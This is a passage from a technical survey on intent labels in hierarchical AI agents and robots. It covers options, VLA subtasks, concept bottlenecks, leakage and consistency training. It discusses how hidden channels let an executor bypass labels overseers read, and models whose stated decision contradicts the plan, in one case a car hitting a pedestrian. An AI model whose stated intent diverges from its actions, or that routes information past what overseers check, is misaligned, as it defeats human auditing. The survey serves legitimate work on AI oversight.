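This rule is biased toward short options. When the decider always picks the best option, V(s) is the value of that option, so the advantage is at most zero. Training then raises the stopping probability wherever the current option is even slightly worse than the best one, and never lowers it. The reward doesn't favor longer options, because an agent can in theory solve any task of this kind with single-step actions. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options trained only for reward will "tend to disappear" in the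 long run.

Learning can also fail in the opposite way, with one option taking over the whole task. An option's policy covers every situation, so a single flexible option can do everything, and the reward gives the agent no reason to use the others. An overseer learns little from the label in either case, because it changes at every step in the first and never changes in the second.

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding 0.01 to the advantage. Suppose the best option is worth 5.000 and the current one 4.996. The advantage is −0.004, which would shorten the current option, but adding 0.01 makes it +0.006, which lengthens the option. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) instead subtracts a deliberation cost from the reward each time the agent switches to a new option. If the cost is too small, the options still shrink, and if it exceeds anything the agent could gain by switching,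 the agent keeps its first option forever.

A single fixed penalty for dropping a label is unlikely to suit every situation. A car might reasonably keep a label on an open road but drop it readily near a crosswalk. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with one that the agent learns for each combination of situation and option. Another approach separates the stopping rule that the agent follows while acting from the one it is learning about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, credits this idea to Harutyunyan and colleagues, who used it to learn short options from the experience of running longer ones.

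These remedies control how long options last, but they don't make options meaningful to people. People can sometimes interpret the learned options anyway. When Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with only two options on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, one option specialized in sequences that used the "up" button and the other in sequences that used "down". In the four-room grid, the learned options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as important. But people worked out these meanings after training by watching the agent, and further training could change an option's behavior without changing the name people had given it.

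Learned options usually lack a meaningful start set too. Bacon and colleagues assume that every option is available everywhere, and call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) makes the same assumption and notes that it is common. Under this assumption, a car could begin "yield" 6 meters from the crosswalk at full speed.

### Robots that use language as the option's name

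Designers of language-controlled robots name a behavior first, then train the robot to perform it. In a hierarchical VLA model, the decider writes a subtask such as "reach for the carrot", and the executor turns this text and the camera images into movement. These subtasks are not strictly intent labels, because the decider can usually write any phrase instead of choosing from a fixed list. But they serve the same purpose, and they show what happens when people choose the names.

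Wulff, Tavella and colleagues distinguish two designs in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026). In RT-H (2024) and π0.5 (2025), the same model learns to write the subtask and to produce the movement. Hi Robot (2025) uses a separate model to write the subtask. Using two models gives an overseer an obvious place to step in, since the text has to pass from one to the other. In a single model, information about the coming movement may also travel through its internal state, bypassing the written subtask.

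Separate models can also have a bypass. The executor that Wulff and colleagues built for a block-pushing task receives both the overall instruction, such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line", and the current subtask, so it could in principle follow the instruction and ignore the subtask. When they replaced human-written subtasks with ones written by the decider, the average error of the paths rose only from 0.158 to 0.164. This is weak evidence that the executor made little use of the subtask. The paths had almost no directional similarity to the recorded ones in either case, so the executor may simply have been too poor at the task for the wording to matter. Wulff and colleagues note that developers usually train the two outputs separately and judge the robot by task success, and that there is no established measure of how well subtask and movement agree.

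*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai et al., 2026) describes a household robot whose decider writes a subtask at every step of its control loop. Subtasks have no separate stopping condition, so the executor continues with the current one until the decider writes a different one, then starts on that.

To do that at the right time, the decider needs a memory. When the robot cooks eggs with tomatoes, adding salt hardly changes the camera image. Robots that worked directly from the full recipe tended to salt the dish repeatedly or not at all, and none of the four systems tested this way completed the dish in ten attempts. With a decider that kept a record of finished steps, Cai and colleagues' robot succeeded four times in ten. The stopping rule for salting therefore has to depend on history, as does the ten-second limit on yielding. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning,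 makes a similar point about a robot that washes a cup. Completing the washing motions doesn't show that the cup is clean, so the robot needs a separate way to check.

Across four household tasks, adding the decider raised successes from 11 to 18 out of 40 attempts. Four of the seven extra successes came from the egg dish, while both versions succeeded at making milk tea in five of ten attempts. So the subtasks helped mainly where the robot had to keep track of what it had already done.

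A wrong subtask can be worse than a clumsy movement, because the robot may carry it out perfectly and the decider may not detect the mistake until, say, the egg is in the wrong bowl. Cai and colleagues therefore added a search for when the decider is uncertain. The decider proposes several subtasks, a second model predicts an image of the scene after each, and a third scores the results. The search can look several subtasks ahead. A final model reads the best candidates and writes the subtask for the executor. Over three tasks, the search raised the number of successes from 16 to 23 out of 30. However, an overseer might not be able to see the predicted consequences of the chosen subtask, because the final model may write one that was not among the candidates.

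### When "grasp the screw" produces an ear of corn

Naming an option in plain language doesn't guarantee that the executor can carry it out. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot that was supposed to put a screw on a plate. The decider, Google's Gemini 3.0, could issue only subtasks. It issued "grasp the screw", and the executor picked up a toy ear of corn. The decider detected the error, issued a command to release the corn, and repeated "grasp the screw". The executor picked up the corn again, then picked up a mushroom on the next two attempts.

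The word "screw" did not appear in the executor's training data, so "grasp the screw" did not tell the executor which object to take, though the phrase is clear to a person when only one screw is on the table. A read-back rule has to identify the object, because a rule that checked only whether the gripper had closed on something would count the label and action as matching all four times. An attentive auditor might suspect the error from the sequence of labels, since a robot that has just grasped a screw shouldn't need to release the corn.

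Other robots make similar mistakes with words they should know. Cai and colleagues report that LingBot-VLA, a system they compared with their own, usually moved the arm it was told to use but tended to pick up whatever lay nearby. It put away an eyelash curler only three times in ten.

Some commands are ambiguous even to people. When Chen, Bhatia and colleagues told their executor to "move left", it usually moved left and down toward an object it could pick up, because leftward movements with an empty gripper had led to that in its training data. If two objects were on the left, it might go for either. An auditor could confirm that the arm had moved left, but couldn't tell from the label which object the robot was going to take.

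The remedy was to train the executor on several styles of command. Besides tasks and subtasks, it accepts commands that specify simple motions, paths for the gripper or positions in the camera image, such as "pick up the object at [x, y]". A position can identify an object that the executor has no name for. Giving the decider a choice of styles raised average progress on a set of multi-step tasks from 64% to 84%, and progress on the screw task from 30% to 80%.

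The commands that work best for the executor are not always the easiest for a person to read. "Pick up the object at [126, 64]" is precise, but an auditor needs the image from that moment to tell whether the object was a screw or a mushroom. A record could keep both the object's name, "screw", and its coordinates. The auditor could then check whether the decider had pointed at the right object before checking whether the executor had picked it up.

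### Binding oneself to a subset of maneuvers

A label can also bind an agent by ruling out some of its later choices. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a highway simulator. One self-driving car travels in the right-hand lane while another has to merge from the entrance ramp. The highway car can keep going, change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, speed up or slow down. Its intent is a subset of these five maneuvers, and it may choose only from that subset until the simulated episode ends.

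Five maneuvers allow 2⁵ = 32 subsets, but most are useless or impossible here. Mahajan and Zhang used four of these subsets. The car either keeps going throughout, or keeps going except for one lane change to the left, one speed-up or one slow-down. They also required the car to use every maneuver in its subset at least once. Without this rule, a car that announced "keep going or change lane" could stay in its lane throughout, and the merging car would learn very little from the announcement.

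The merging car learned to drive by reinforcement learning, with access to the highway car's intent in some runs and without it in others. The highway car behaved the same way in both cases, so any difference came from the information. With the intent, all five training runs produced a merging car that never crashed. Without it, one run in five produced crashes when the highway car kept going, and up to two in five did when it slowed down. Snapshots of successful merges show that the intent helps because a merging car that knows the highway car will slow down can go ahead of it at full speed, while one that doesn't know has to brake and fit in behind an already slow vehicle.

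The announcement doesn't specify when the highway car will change lanes. The car can do so at 220, 250 or 280 meters along the road, and the merging zone runs from 230 to 310 meters. In one trained example, the merging car waited until the 280-meter point, by which time the highway car was certain to have changed lanes. If the highway car had also committed to a position, the merging car could have merged sooner in many cases.

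Hand-written rules force the highway car to keep its commitment, so the experiment shows how much a reliable commitment helps the other party. It doesn't show whether an agent that learns its own behavior would keep one. A car committed to "keep going or go faster" also can't slow down, even if a tire comes off the truck ahead. On a real road, it would need an exception for emergencies, and the merging driver would need to know what counts as one.

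An auditor can check a subset more easily than an option. Any maneuver outside the subset is immediately a violation, whatever the reason for it. With an option, the auditor has to judge whether the whole course of action fitted the option's name and ended when it should have.

### Holding a label or choosing again

The systems in this section differ widely in when a label can change.

| System | Label | When it can change |
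|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and Zhang | Subset of five maneuvers | At the end of the episode |
| Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, with Gemini as decider | Text command | Every 20 steps |
| Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, with a specially trained decider | Text command | Every 5 steps |
| Cai and colleagues | Subtask text | Every step of the control loop |
| Bacon and colleagues | Numbered option | Any step, with a learned probability |

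Long commitments are easier to audit because there are fewer to review, and each covers enough motion to show whether the agent did what it stated. They also give a counterparty time to plan. But they make the agent slower to react. A car moving at 8 meters per second travels 16 meters before it can change a label that binds for two seconds, compared with 0.8 meters if it chooses a label ten times a second.

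But the car chooses a label ten times a second, so "yield" commits it to very little. The car might change its label thirty times in the several seconds a pedestrian needs to cross. In the left-turn example, a single change was enough to produce a large say-exec gap.

This conflict is limited because an agent can do much of its reacting within an option. If the pedestrian stumbles, a car that is already yielding can brake harder or wait longer under the same label. The car has to wait for a new label only when its reaction would contradict the current one. Gao and colleagues observe that slow planning and fast physical correction can coexist in a robot as long as their outputs remain consistent.

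For those reactions, a designer can let the car interrupt some labels more easily than others. The car could switch from "assert toward the pedestrian" to "yield" at any moment, but switch back only after the pedestrian has cleared the path or waved. This would protect the pedestrian better than a fixed two-second commitment, since the car would keep yielding for as long as the pedestrian needs and the rule would never delay braking.

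The same rule would be dangerous toward the van. Once the car is halfway across the van's lane, a switch from "assert" to "yield" could leave it stopped in the van's path. The start set can prevent this by making "yield toward the van" available only while the car can still stop before the lane. After that, the car has to finish crossing. An overseer who wants to replace the label needs to know where that point is, because a replacement that was safe a second earlier may now cause a crash.

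An agent can also delay committing to an intent. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of choosing between two rewards, that delay is the best policy when the alternatives are hard to tell apart and waiting does little harm. This is often true for a self-driving car that can't yet predict whether a pedestrian will cross, and the car can ease off the accelerator while it gathers more information. If its only labels are "yield" and "assert", it has to output one of them and will probably change it a moment later. A label such as "undecided" would be more accurate, but it would need a time limit, since the pedestrian may be waiting for the car to act.

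## Forcing decisions through named variables: concept bottlenecks and leakage

Even a label that commits an agent for the right length of time has no effect if the executor ignores it. A designer can prevent this by giving the executor only the label as input. Researchers have mostly studied this arrangement in image classifiers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that turn an image into a short list of variables with names people understand, then compute their output from those variables alone.

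"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes a network that grades knee arthritis from x-rays. Its first half, g, takes in the image x and estimates ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Its second half, f, takes in the ten estimates and outputs a grade from 0 to 3. The whole network is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the grade only through the ten estimates. In an agent, g would be the decider and f the executor.

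### Three ways to train the two halves

The training data contain radiologists' values for the findings as well as the grade, so f can learn from either the true findings or g's estimates of them. In independent training, f learns from the true findings and receives g's estimates only when the network is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its estimates, which lets f adapt to g's usual mistakes. In joint training, both halves learn at once by minimizing

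error in the grade + λ × error in the findings

The weight λ determines how closely the estimates must match the radiologists' values. If λ is small, training can distort the estimates in whatever way improves the grade.

Koh and colleagues also trained networks to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing color. The table compares the three methods with an ordinary network that has no concepts.

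| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. It reduced accuracy somewhat on birds, although joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy.

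### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that estimate, and f then computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing estimates with true values. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independently trained network did best because its second half had learned from true values.

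Corrections can also make results worse. In a jointly trained network with λ = 0.01, the estimates no longer matched the findings well, and replacing them with true values slightly increased the error. An overseer who replaces "assert" with "yield" could likewise make the executor's actions worse if the executor learned from a decider that used "yield" differently than the overseer does.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a classifier that works from a written caption of the image. Adding one concept typical of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. However, the researchers needed to know the correct class to choose the concept. The experiment shows that the classifier responds to its caption, but a user who doesn't already know the correct class may improve its accuracy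 less.

### Teams of agents with named concepts

Agents can learn concepts and actions together. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of game-playing agents whose actions depended only on their concept estimates, using the loss

L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the agent's actions earn more reward. L_C is the error in the agent's concepts, such as the position of a teammate, and the game supplies their true values during training. In the three games, agents cooked soup together, shared the work of cleaning a river, or played capture the flag. With λ up to 0.5, agents with a bottleneck earned as much reward as agents without one. Above 0.75 their performance fell, and at 5 or more it fell to zero in all but the simplest setting, because the agents learned the concepts at the expense of learning the game.

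Grupen then overwrote some of the estimates to find out what the agents relied on. In a kitchen where either agent could make soup alone, overwriting every estimate about the teammate ruined the results of a pair that shared the work but didn't hurt a pair that worked separately. Overwriting one concept at a time showed that cooperating agents relied mainly on which way the teammate was facing. When Grupen removed that concept and trained new agents, they relied on whether the teammate was carrying soup. So accurately naming the concepts doesn't show which of them controls the agent's behavior.

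*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loss, without the weight λ, for a game of tag between two teams of robots. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders try to tag them first. Only the defenders learn, and their concepts are whether an opponent is within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and the direction and position of each opponent.

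One version of the defenders lacked the directions and positions but had a bypass, a set of unnamed numbers that carried extra information to the part that chose the action. Another version used all these concepts and had no bypass. The researchers trained both in simulation and then ran them on real robots, playing 20 games in each condition.

| Defenders, two against two | Wins in simulation | Wins with real robots | Real robots, concepts corrected |
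|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts, no bypass | 83% | 25% | 95% |
| Fewer concepts, with bypass | 51% | 10% | 0% |
| No concepts | 19% | 35% | – |

The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, which made many of the concept estimates wrong. Correcting the estimates at every step raised the wins of the defenders without a bypass from 5 to 19 out of 20. Corrections didn't help the defenders with a bypass, but those defenders also lacked the concepts for directions and positions, which could explain the failure by itself. The defenders without a bypass won only 20% of their real games when Zabounidis and colleagues corrected every concept except those two.

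### "Pedestrian ahead" and "I will yield"

Most of these concepts describe the world. "Pedestrian ahead" is already true or false when the car outputs it, so an auditor can check it against the camera image immediately. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, made this kind of check on a robot's concepts, such as whether an object was in its grip, and found an average accuracy of 91.9%. "I will yield" describes a future action, which the image doesn't show. An auditor can compare it with the car's plan, but has to wait for the motion to find out whether the car yielded.

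The tag game has concepts of both kinds. "Range" is a fact about the robots' positions. "Target", the opponent that a defender is pursuing, is an intention, and no fact about the arena makes one choice correct. Zabounidis and colleagues trained this concept using their own rule, under which a defender starts with the nearest opponent and keeps that target until someone tags it. Correcting "target" therefore means imposing the rule's choice on the robot. In the same way, an overseer who changes "assert" to "yield" gives the car an order, whether or not the car's choice was a mistake.

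World concepts can reveal that an agent has a bad reason for an intention it carries out perfectly. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent trained to play Pong using named objects and the relations between them. Its decision rules showed that it positioned its paddle by the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball almost exactly. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent played no better than chance. They solved the problem by removing the opponent from the list of concepts. An intent label such as "move up" would not have revealed the problem, because it would have matched the agent's motion throughout.

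A car could use both kinds in sequence, so that "pedestrian on the crosswalk" leads to "yield" and "yield" leads to the motion. An auditor could then check the stated fact immediately and the intention later.

### Sixty-four clusters without names

People chose the concepts in all these systems, but software can also find categories by itself. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) did this for agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. Part of a trained agent's network turns each board position into 128 numbers. Pravetz used a standard algorithm to group positions with similar numbers into 64 clusters, then trained a new policy that receives only the label of the current position's cluster. The new policy won 99.1% of its games against a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

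To test whether the clusters affect the moves, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the cluster number in each with five alternatives in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. Some effect was inevitable, because the policy chooses its move from the cluster number alone, apart from a ban on illegal moves. The figure therefore mainly measures how often different clusters lead to different moves.

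In another test, Pravetz measured how much each cluster matters by making the agent play a random legal move whenever the board belonged to that cluster. For cluster 16, which covers 15.4% of positions, this reduced the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For cluster 47, the most common at 33.0%, the win rate fell by only 9.4 percentage points. An auditor who examined only the most common labels could therefore miss the most important one.

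The win rates are weak evidence about strategy because this opponent is easy to beat. Another of Pravetz's agents won 98% of its games even though its policy always received the same input, because all its boards fell into a single cluster.

The clusters depend partly on the random starting point of the sorting algorithm. When Pravetz repeated the sorting from different starting points, agreement between the groupings was only 0.214 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. A second measure gave 0.587, which Pravetz takes as evidence of a shared underlying structure. Even so, a name that suits the boards in cluster 16 in one run, such as "defend the corner", may not suit any cluster in the next.

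A name can also describe the positions well without predicting the action. Pravetz applied the same method to Breakout, a video game where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The agent's score fell from 15.1 to 0.3 points per life, the same as random play. Similar images were in the same cluster even when they required opposite moves, because the right move depends on where the ball is heading. "Ball near the middle" might be an accurate name for such a cluster, but an overseer couldn't use it to predict which way the paddle will go.

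A cluster should have a human-readable name only if people who know the name can predict which new positions belong to it and what the agent will do there. Pravetz didn't test this and refers to the clusters by number.

### What a soft score can carry

Names chosen by people can also mislead if a variable carries information beyond what its name describes, which is called leakage. Suppose the decider outputs a score for "yield" between 0 and 1, giving 0.81 when the pedestrian is 10 meters away and 0.84 at 12 meters. An overseer reads "yield" both times, but the executor can learn to recover the distance from the score.

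Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage using images of handwritten digits. They removed all the fours and fives, then trained a network to estimate the probabilities that a digit was a four or a five. The correct answer was always no, so it gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. But a second network that received only the two probabilities could tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities depend on how closely a digit resembles a four or a five, which is a clue to which digit it is. The first network wasn't trained to tell odd digits from even ones, so leakage can occur even when nothing in training rewards it.

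In another experiment, the correct output was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. If it knew just the signs of those two, it could be sure of the answer when they agreed and would have to guess when they differed. A common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. The two signs differ in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of all pairs tie:

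AUC = 1 − (1/4 × 1/2) = 0.875

A network given the true signs scored exactly this. Mahinpei and colleagues' jointly trained model reached 0.999 with two soft scores, so those scores must also have carried information about the third number.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each variable to predict its concept but allows it to contain anything else, in the worst case the entire image. They add a penalty that pulls a variable toward one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent, so that two images with the same concept produce nearly the same value.

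Discrete labels also make corrections better defined, because there is only one way to write "yield". With ordinary soft scores, it's unclear what number a person should enter for "present". Koh and colleagues used a value near the top of the range seen in training, but overwriting the old score loses any extra information it held.

### Testing for leakage

One way to define leakage uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states that a concept leaks information about the output if

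I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the model's variable, C is the concept's true value and Y is the correct output. In the digits experiment, C is always "no", so the right-hand side is zero, but the 69% accuracy shows that the left-hand side is nonzero. A variable can also leak information about another concept. For example, the score for "yield to the pedestrian" might reveal the position of the van.

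These quantities are hard to calculate for continuous variables. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate them with trained classifiers and find that some classifiers give more stable results than others. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler method, comparing a classifier trained on the model's concepts with one trained on the true concepts and counting any advantage of the first as leakage. It also warns that accurate concepts can leak, and that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't make the model perform worse.

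Grupen tested the river-cleaning agents by replacing all their estimates with true values. If the agents had hidden useful information in the estimates, the replacement would have destroyed it and hurt their performance. Their reward fell only slightly, which suggests little leakage.

Comparisons with true values are hard to apply to intentions, since "yield" has no true value in the scene. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that doesn't need this comparison. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels are unrelated to the images, and retrains the model. If the retrained model still predicts the output well, the information must be getting through another way. In the paper's tests, a model that used continuous concept values leaked strongly. A designer could shuffle "yield" and "assert" among recorded scenes in the same way.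 If the executor received only the decider's scores and still learned to stop for pedestrians, the scores would be leaking.

### At most 14,400 bits an hour

Discrete labels put a ceiling on leakage. A choice among four labels carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the decider outputs a label twice a second, the executor receives at most 4 bits a second, or

4 × 3,600 = 14,400 bits an hour

That is 1,800 bytes, about a page of plain text. If the decider instead passed on four soft scores, each stored as a 32-bit number, the limit would be 64 times higher.

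The actual information flow is usually well below the ceiling, because some labels are more common than others. If the car outputs "keep" 90% of the time and the other three labels equally often, each label carries about 0.63 bits on average, or roughly 4,500 bits an hour. More detailed labels raise the ceiling. For example, the 243 combinations of labels toward five road users can carry up to 7.9 bits per decision.

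Limiting how much information each label can carry doesn't guarantee that labels keep their intended meanings. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry more information about the images than expected when there were enough of them. A sequence of labels can also carry extra information. If the executor remembers the last three labels, it can distinguish 4³ = 64 sequences, so "slow, keep, slow" could come to mean something that no single label does. A designer can prevent this by giving the executor no memory of earlier labels, but then it can't use them for legitimate purposes either.

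### What it costs to close the bypass

Four bits a second is far too little information to drive a car. Even in Breakout, which is much simpler, a single cluster number out of 64 wasn't enough to follow the ball. Driving models therefore usually have a bypass. In *Commit2Drive*, for example, the executor receives the scene as well as the label. The limit of 14,400 bits an hour then applies only to the label, and the executor can get any amount of information from the cameras, so the label is no longer a bottleneck.

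Koh and colleagues explain why a bypass interferes with corrections. If the overseer changes "pedestrian ahead" from no to yes, the executor may still be estimating from the image whether a pedestrian is there, and it may follow its own conflicting answer instead.

How much a bypass improves performance depends on what the named variables leave out. For x-rays, the ten findings were enough without a bypass. In the tag game, defenders without the direction and position concepts won 23% of simulated games with no bypass and 51% with one. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers on 22 attributes instead of 112. The classifier without a bypass was right 47.6% of the time, and one with a bypass of 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3%.

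Delfosse and colleagues' agents had no bypass of this kind, yet they matched or beat ordinary agents on all nine Atari games tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose which concepts to keep and gave the agents extra rewards in some games. In the skiing game, agents without this help did worse than random play. The agents also received nearly perfect information about the objects on the screen, which no car has about the objects around it.

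A designer could also keep the bypass but try to remove from it anything that the concepts already cover. Zabounidis and colleagues did this by making the unnamed numbers uncorrelated with the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that uncorrelated variables can still contain information about each other. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it has no correlation with its square, but knowing the number tells you the square.

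### Keeping corrections effective with a bypass

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should accept some leakage, because real lists of concepts are almost never complete. A model can be accurate and still respond to corrections if it keeps the information about each concept in the part that a correction changes and uses the bypass for everything else.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the output when all the concepts have their true values. Since the network is given those values, the easiest thing for it to learn is to use them and rely on the bypass only for what they leave out. The bird classifier with 500 unnamed numbers was trained this way, and its accuracy rose as the researcher corrected more of its concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same as in the model without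 a bypass, compared with 2.0 when the extra term was left out.

These results show that a bypass doesn't necessarily make corrections useless, but they are less reassuring about hidden reasons. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of a model with a bypass, but replies that an incomplete list of concepts never fully explains a decision anyway. But if a model computes its output from 22 yes-or-no values alone, an auditor can rerun the calculation and be sure that nothing else affected it. With 500 unnamed numbers, the auditor can't rule out that the model used something it shouldn't have. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern, but one that applies to neural networks in general.

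The extra training term may also work less well for intent labels. The "true" label for a recorded scene comes from what the driver did next, so it helps the executor most when the driver could plausibly have gone either way, as when a pedestrian is standing at the curb. If the pedestrian is already on the crosswalk, nearly every recorded driver yields, and the executor can still learn to brake when it sees the pedestrian, without using the label. An operator who overrides a mistaken "assert" with "yield" in such a scene may be relying on a link between the label and braking that training barely strengthened.

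Designers could also restrict what the bypass carries. The executor could receive the lane, the position of the crosswalk and the car's own speed, but no information about other road users. It would then have to rely on the label to decide whether to wait. With two labels a second, however, a car moving at 8 meters per second would travel up to 4 meters before it could react to a pedestrian who stepped out. A separate emergency brake could react sooner. It would also bypass the label, but it could only stop the car, so it could never turn "yield" into "assert".

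## Training an agent to do what its label says

An executor that can see the road can choose a path without using the label. The model's structure doesn't force it to use the label, so training has to. Imitating recorded driving isn't enough, because it rewards the right path whether or not the executor used the label to find it.

### Why imitation leaves a gap

Recorded driving pairs each scene with only one label and one path, which is why an executor can ignore its label at no cost. To prove this, Zhang and colleagues take any executor P(x, c), where x is the scene and c is the label. With c*(x) as the label in the recording of that scene, they define a second executor:

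P′(x, c) = P(x, c*(x))

The second executor discards the label it receives and infers the recorded one from the scene, so both executors output the same paths on recorded data. The proof also shows that imitation never tests an executor on a label that doesn't belong to its scene, which matters more to an overseer who wants to replace labels. If the recorded driver asserted and an operator switches the label to "yield", the executor might brake, speed up or carry on as before, and none of these would have changed its training score.

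In practice, an executor may still learn to use its label. Drivers can act differently in scenes that look almost the same, so the label can contain information that the images lack. Zheng and colleagues trained versions of their driving model, DriveMA, by imitation alone, then replaced the model's chosen labels with labels taken from the recorded drive. In the smallest version, the error in the car's position after five seconds fell from 3.62 to 2.47 meters, which could not have happened if the executor ignored its label.

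MindDrive, an earlier model that Zhang and colleagues built on, makes much less use of its labels. Its decider picks one of seven speed commands, such as "slow down" or "maintain moderate speed", and each command selects one of seven candidate paths. Its training did not require the path to match the command's name. On 86% of the frames (single moments of driving) in one test, all seven candidates amounted to the same decision. In simulated driving, the stated decision contradicted the plan on 83.5% of frames. In one case, the stated decision was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but the plan was to accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian.

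The 83.5% figure probably overstates the problem. Three of the seven commands name a speed to maintain, and Zhang and colleagues translate all three as "keep". So when a car accelerates from a standstill to reach a moderate speed, they count its plan as contradicting the command. The most common conflict, found in 63% of all frames, was a "maintain" command paired with a plan to accelerate. But the translation can't explain why the candidate paths for differently named decisions ended only half a meter apart on average.

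MindDrive's training labels were also inaccurate, matching what the recorded driver did over the next three seconds on only 40% of frames. When the model's label and path conflicted, Zhang and colleagues compared both with the recorded driving. The label was wrong in 71% of conflicts and the path in 13%. Forcing MindDrive's paths to follow its labels would therefore have made its driving worse, so a designer needs accurate labels before training an agent to follow them.

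### Separate rewards for the label and the path

DriveMA gets its labels from the recorded motion. Each label has a speed part ("stop", "decelerate", "keep" or "accelerate") and a direction part with ten options, such as "left turn". A program computes the speed part from the next five seconds of the recording. If the car never exceeds 1.333 meters per second and travels less than about two meters, the speed part is "stop". Otherwise the program uses the slope of the speed over time. A slope of −0.448 meters per second squared or less gives "decelerate", 0.429 or more gives "accelerate", and anything between gives "keep". Direction is harder to determine because a path that bends left could be a turn, a lane change or a curve in the road. In such cases the program lists the labels that fit, and a vision model uses the camera images to choose one.

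DriveMA defines its labels differently from Commit2Drive, the model of Zhang and colleagues. A car that brakes from 8 meters per second to a halt within three seconds is labeled "stop" in Commit2Drive but "decelerate" in DriveMA, where "stop" means barely moving throughout. A car that steadily loses 0.4 meters per second every second is labeled "slow" in Commit2Drive and "keep" in DriveMA. An auditor therefore has to compare two systems' read-back rules before comparing their say-do gaps.

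After imitation, DriveMA can still contradict itself. In one example, the car has been standing at a light that is now green. The model outputs "accelerate" and then plans a path that hardly moves. Zheng and colleagues address this with reinforcement learning on 479 samples that include human scores for possible paths. For each scene the model writes eight answers, each consisting of a label and then a path, and the two parts receive separate scores:

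label score = match with the recorded label

path score = driving quality + 0.5 × agreement between path and label

Training subtracts the average score of the eight answers from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the eight scores. Suppose all eight paths are equally good for driving, but only six match their labels. Those six then get about +0.58 and the other two about −1.73, so training makes paths like the six more likely and paths like the two less likely. The label score adjusts only the probabilities of the words in the label, and the path score adjusts only the probabilities of the numbers in the path.

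The table shows the effect of each reward. The driving score measures how well the planned paths match the preferences of human raters.

| Training | Agreement of label and path | Driving score | Driving score, hardest scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 91.31% | 7.893 | 7.189 |
| Path reward | 88.50% | 8.009 | 7.146 |
| Path and label rewards | 91.32% | 8.038 | 7.018 |
| Path and consistency rewards | 98.80% | 8.052 | 7.029 |
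| All three rewards | 98.79% | 8.060 | 7.251 |
| All three, as one score for the whole answer | 95.95% | 7.978 | 7.087 |

Rewarding only the path improved the driving but made the labels less reliable, which a developer who watched only the driving score would have missed. Adding the consistency reward removed most of the disagreement between labels and paths and raised the driving score by another 0.043. That gain may be due to chance, because Zheng and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between training runs. The score fell on the hardest scenes, but the overall results show no sign that consistency made the driving worse.

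The agreement of 98.80% is somewhat overstated, because Zheng and colleagues measure it with the same rule they use as the reward, and that rule merges some labels. "Left turn" and "left lane change" both count as "left", because it is often impossible to tell them apart from a path without a map. If the model output "left turn" and the car then changed lanes to the left, the two would count as consistent.

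### How much one label should describe

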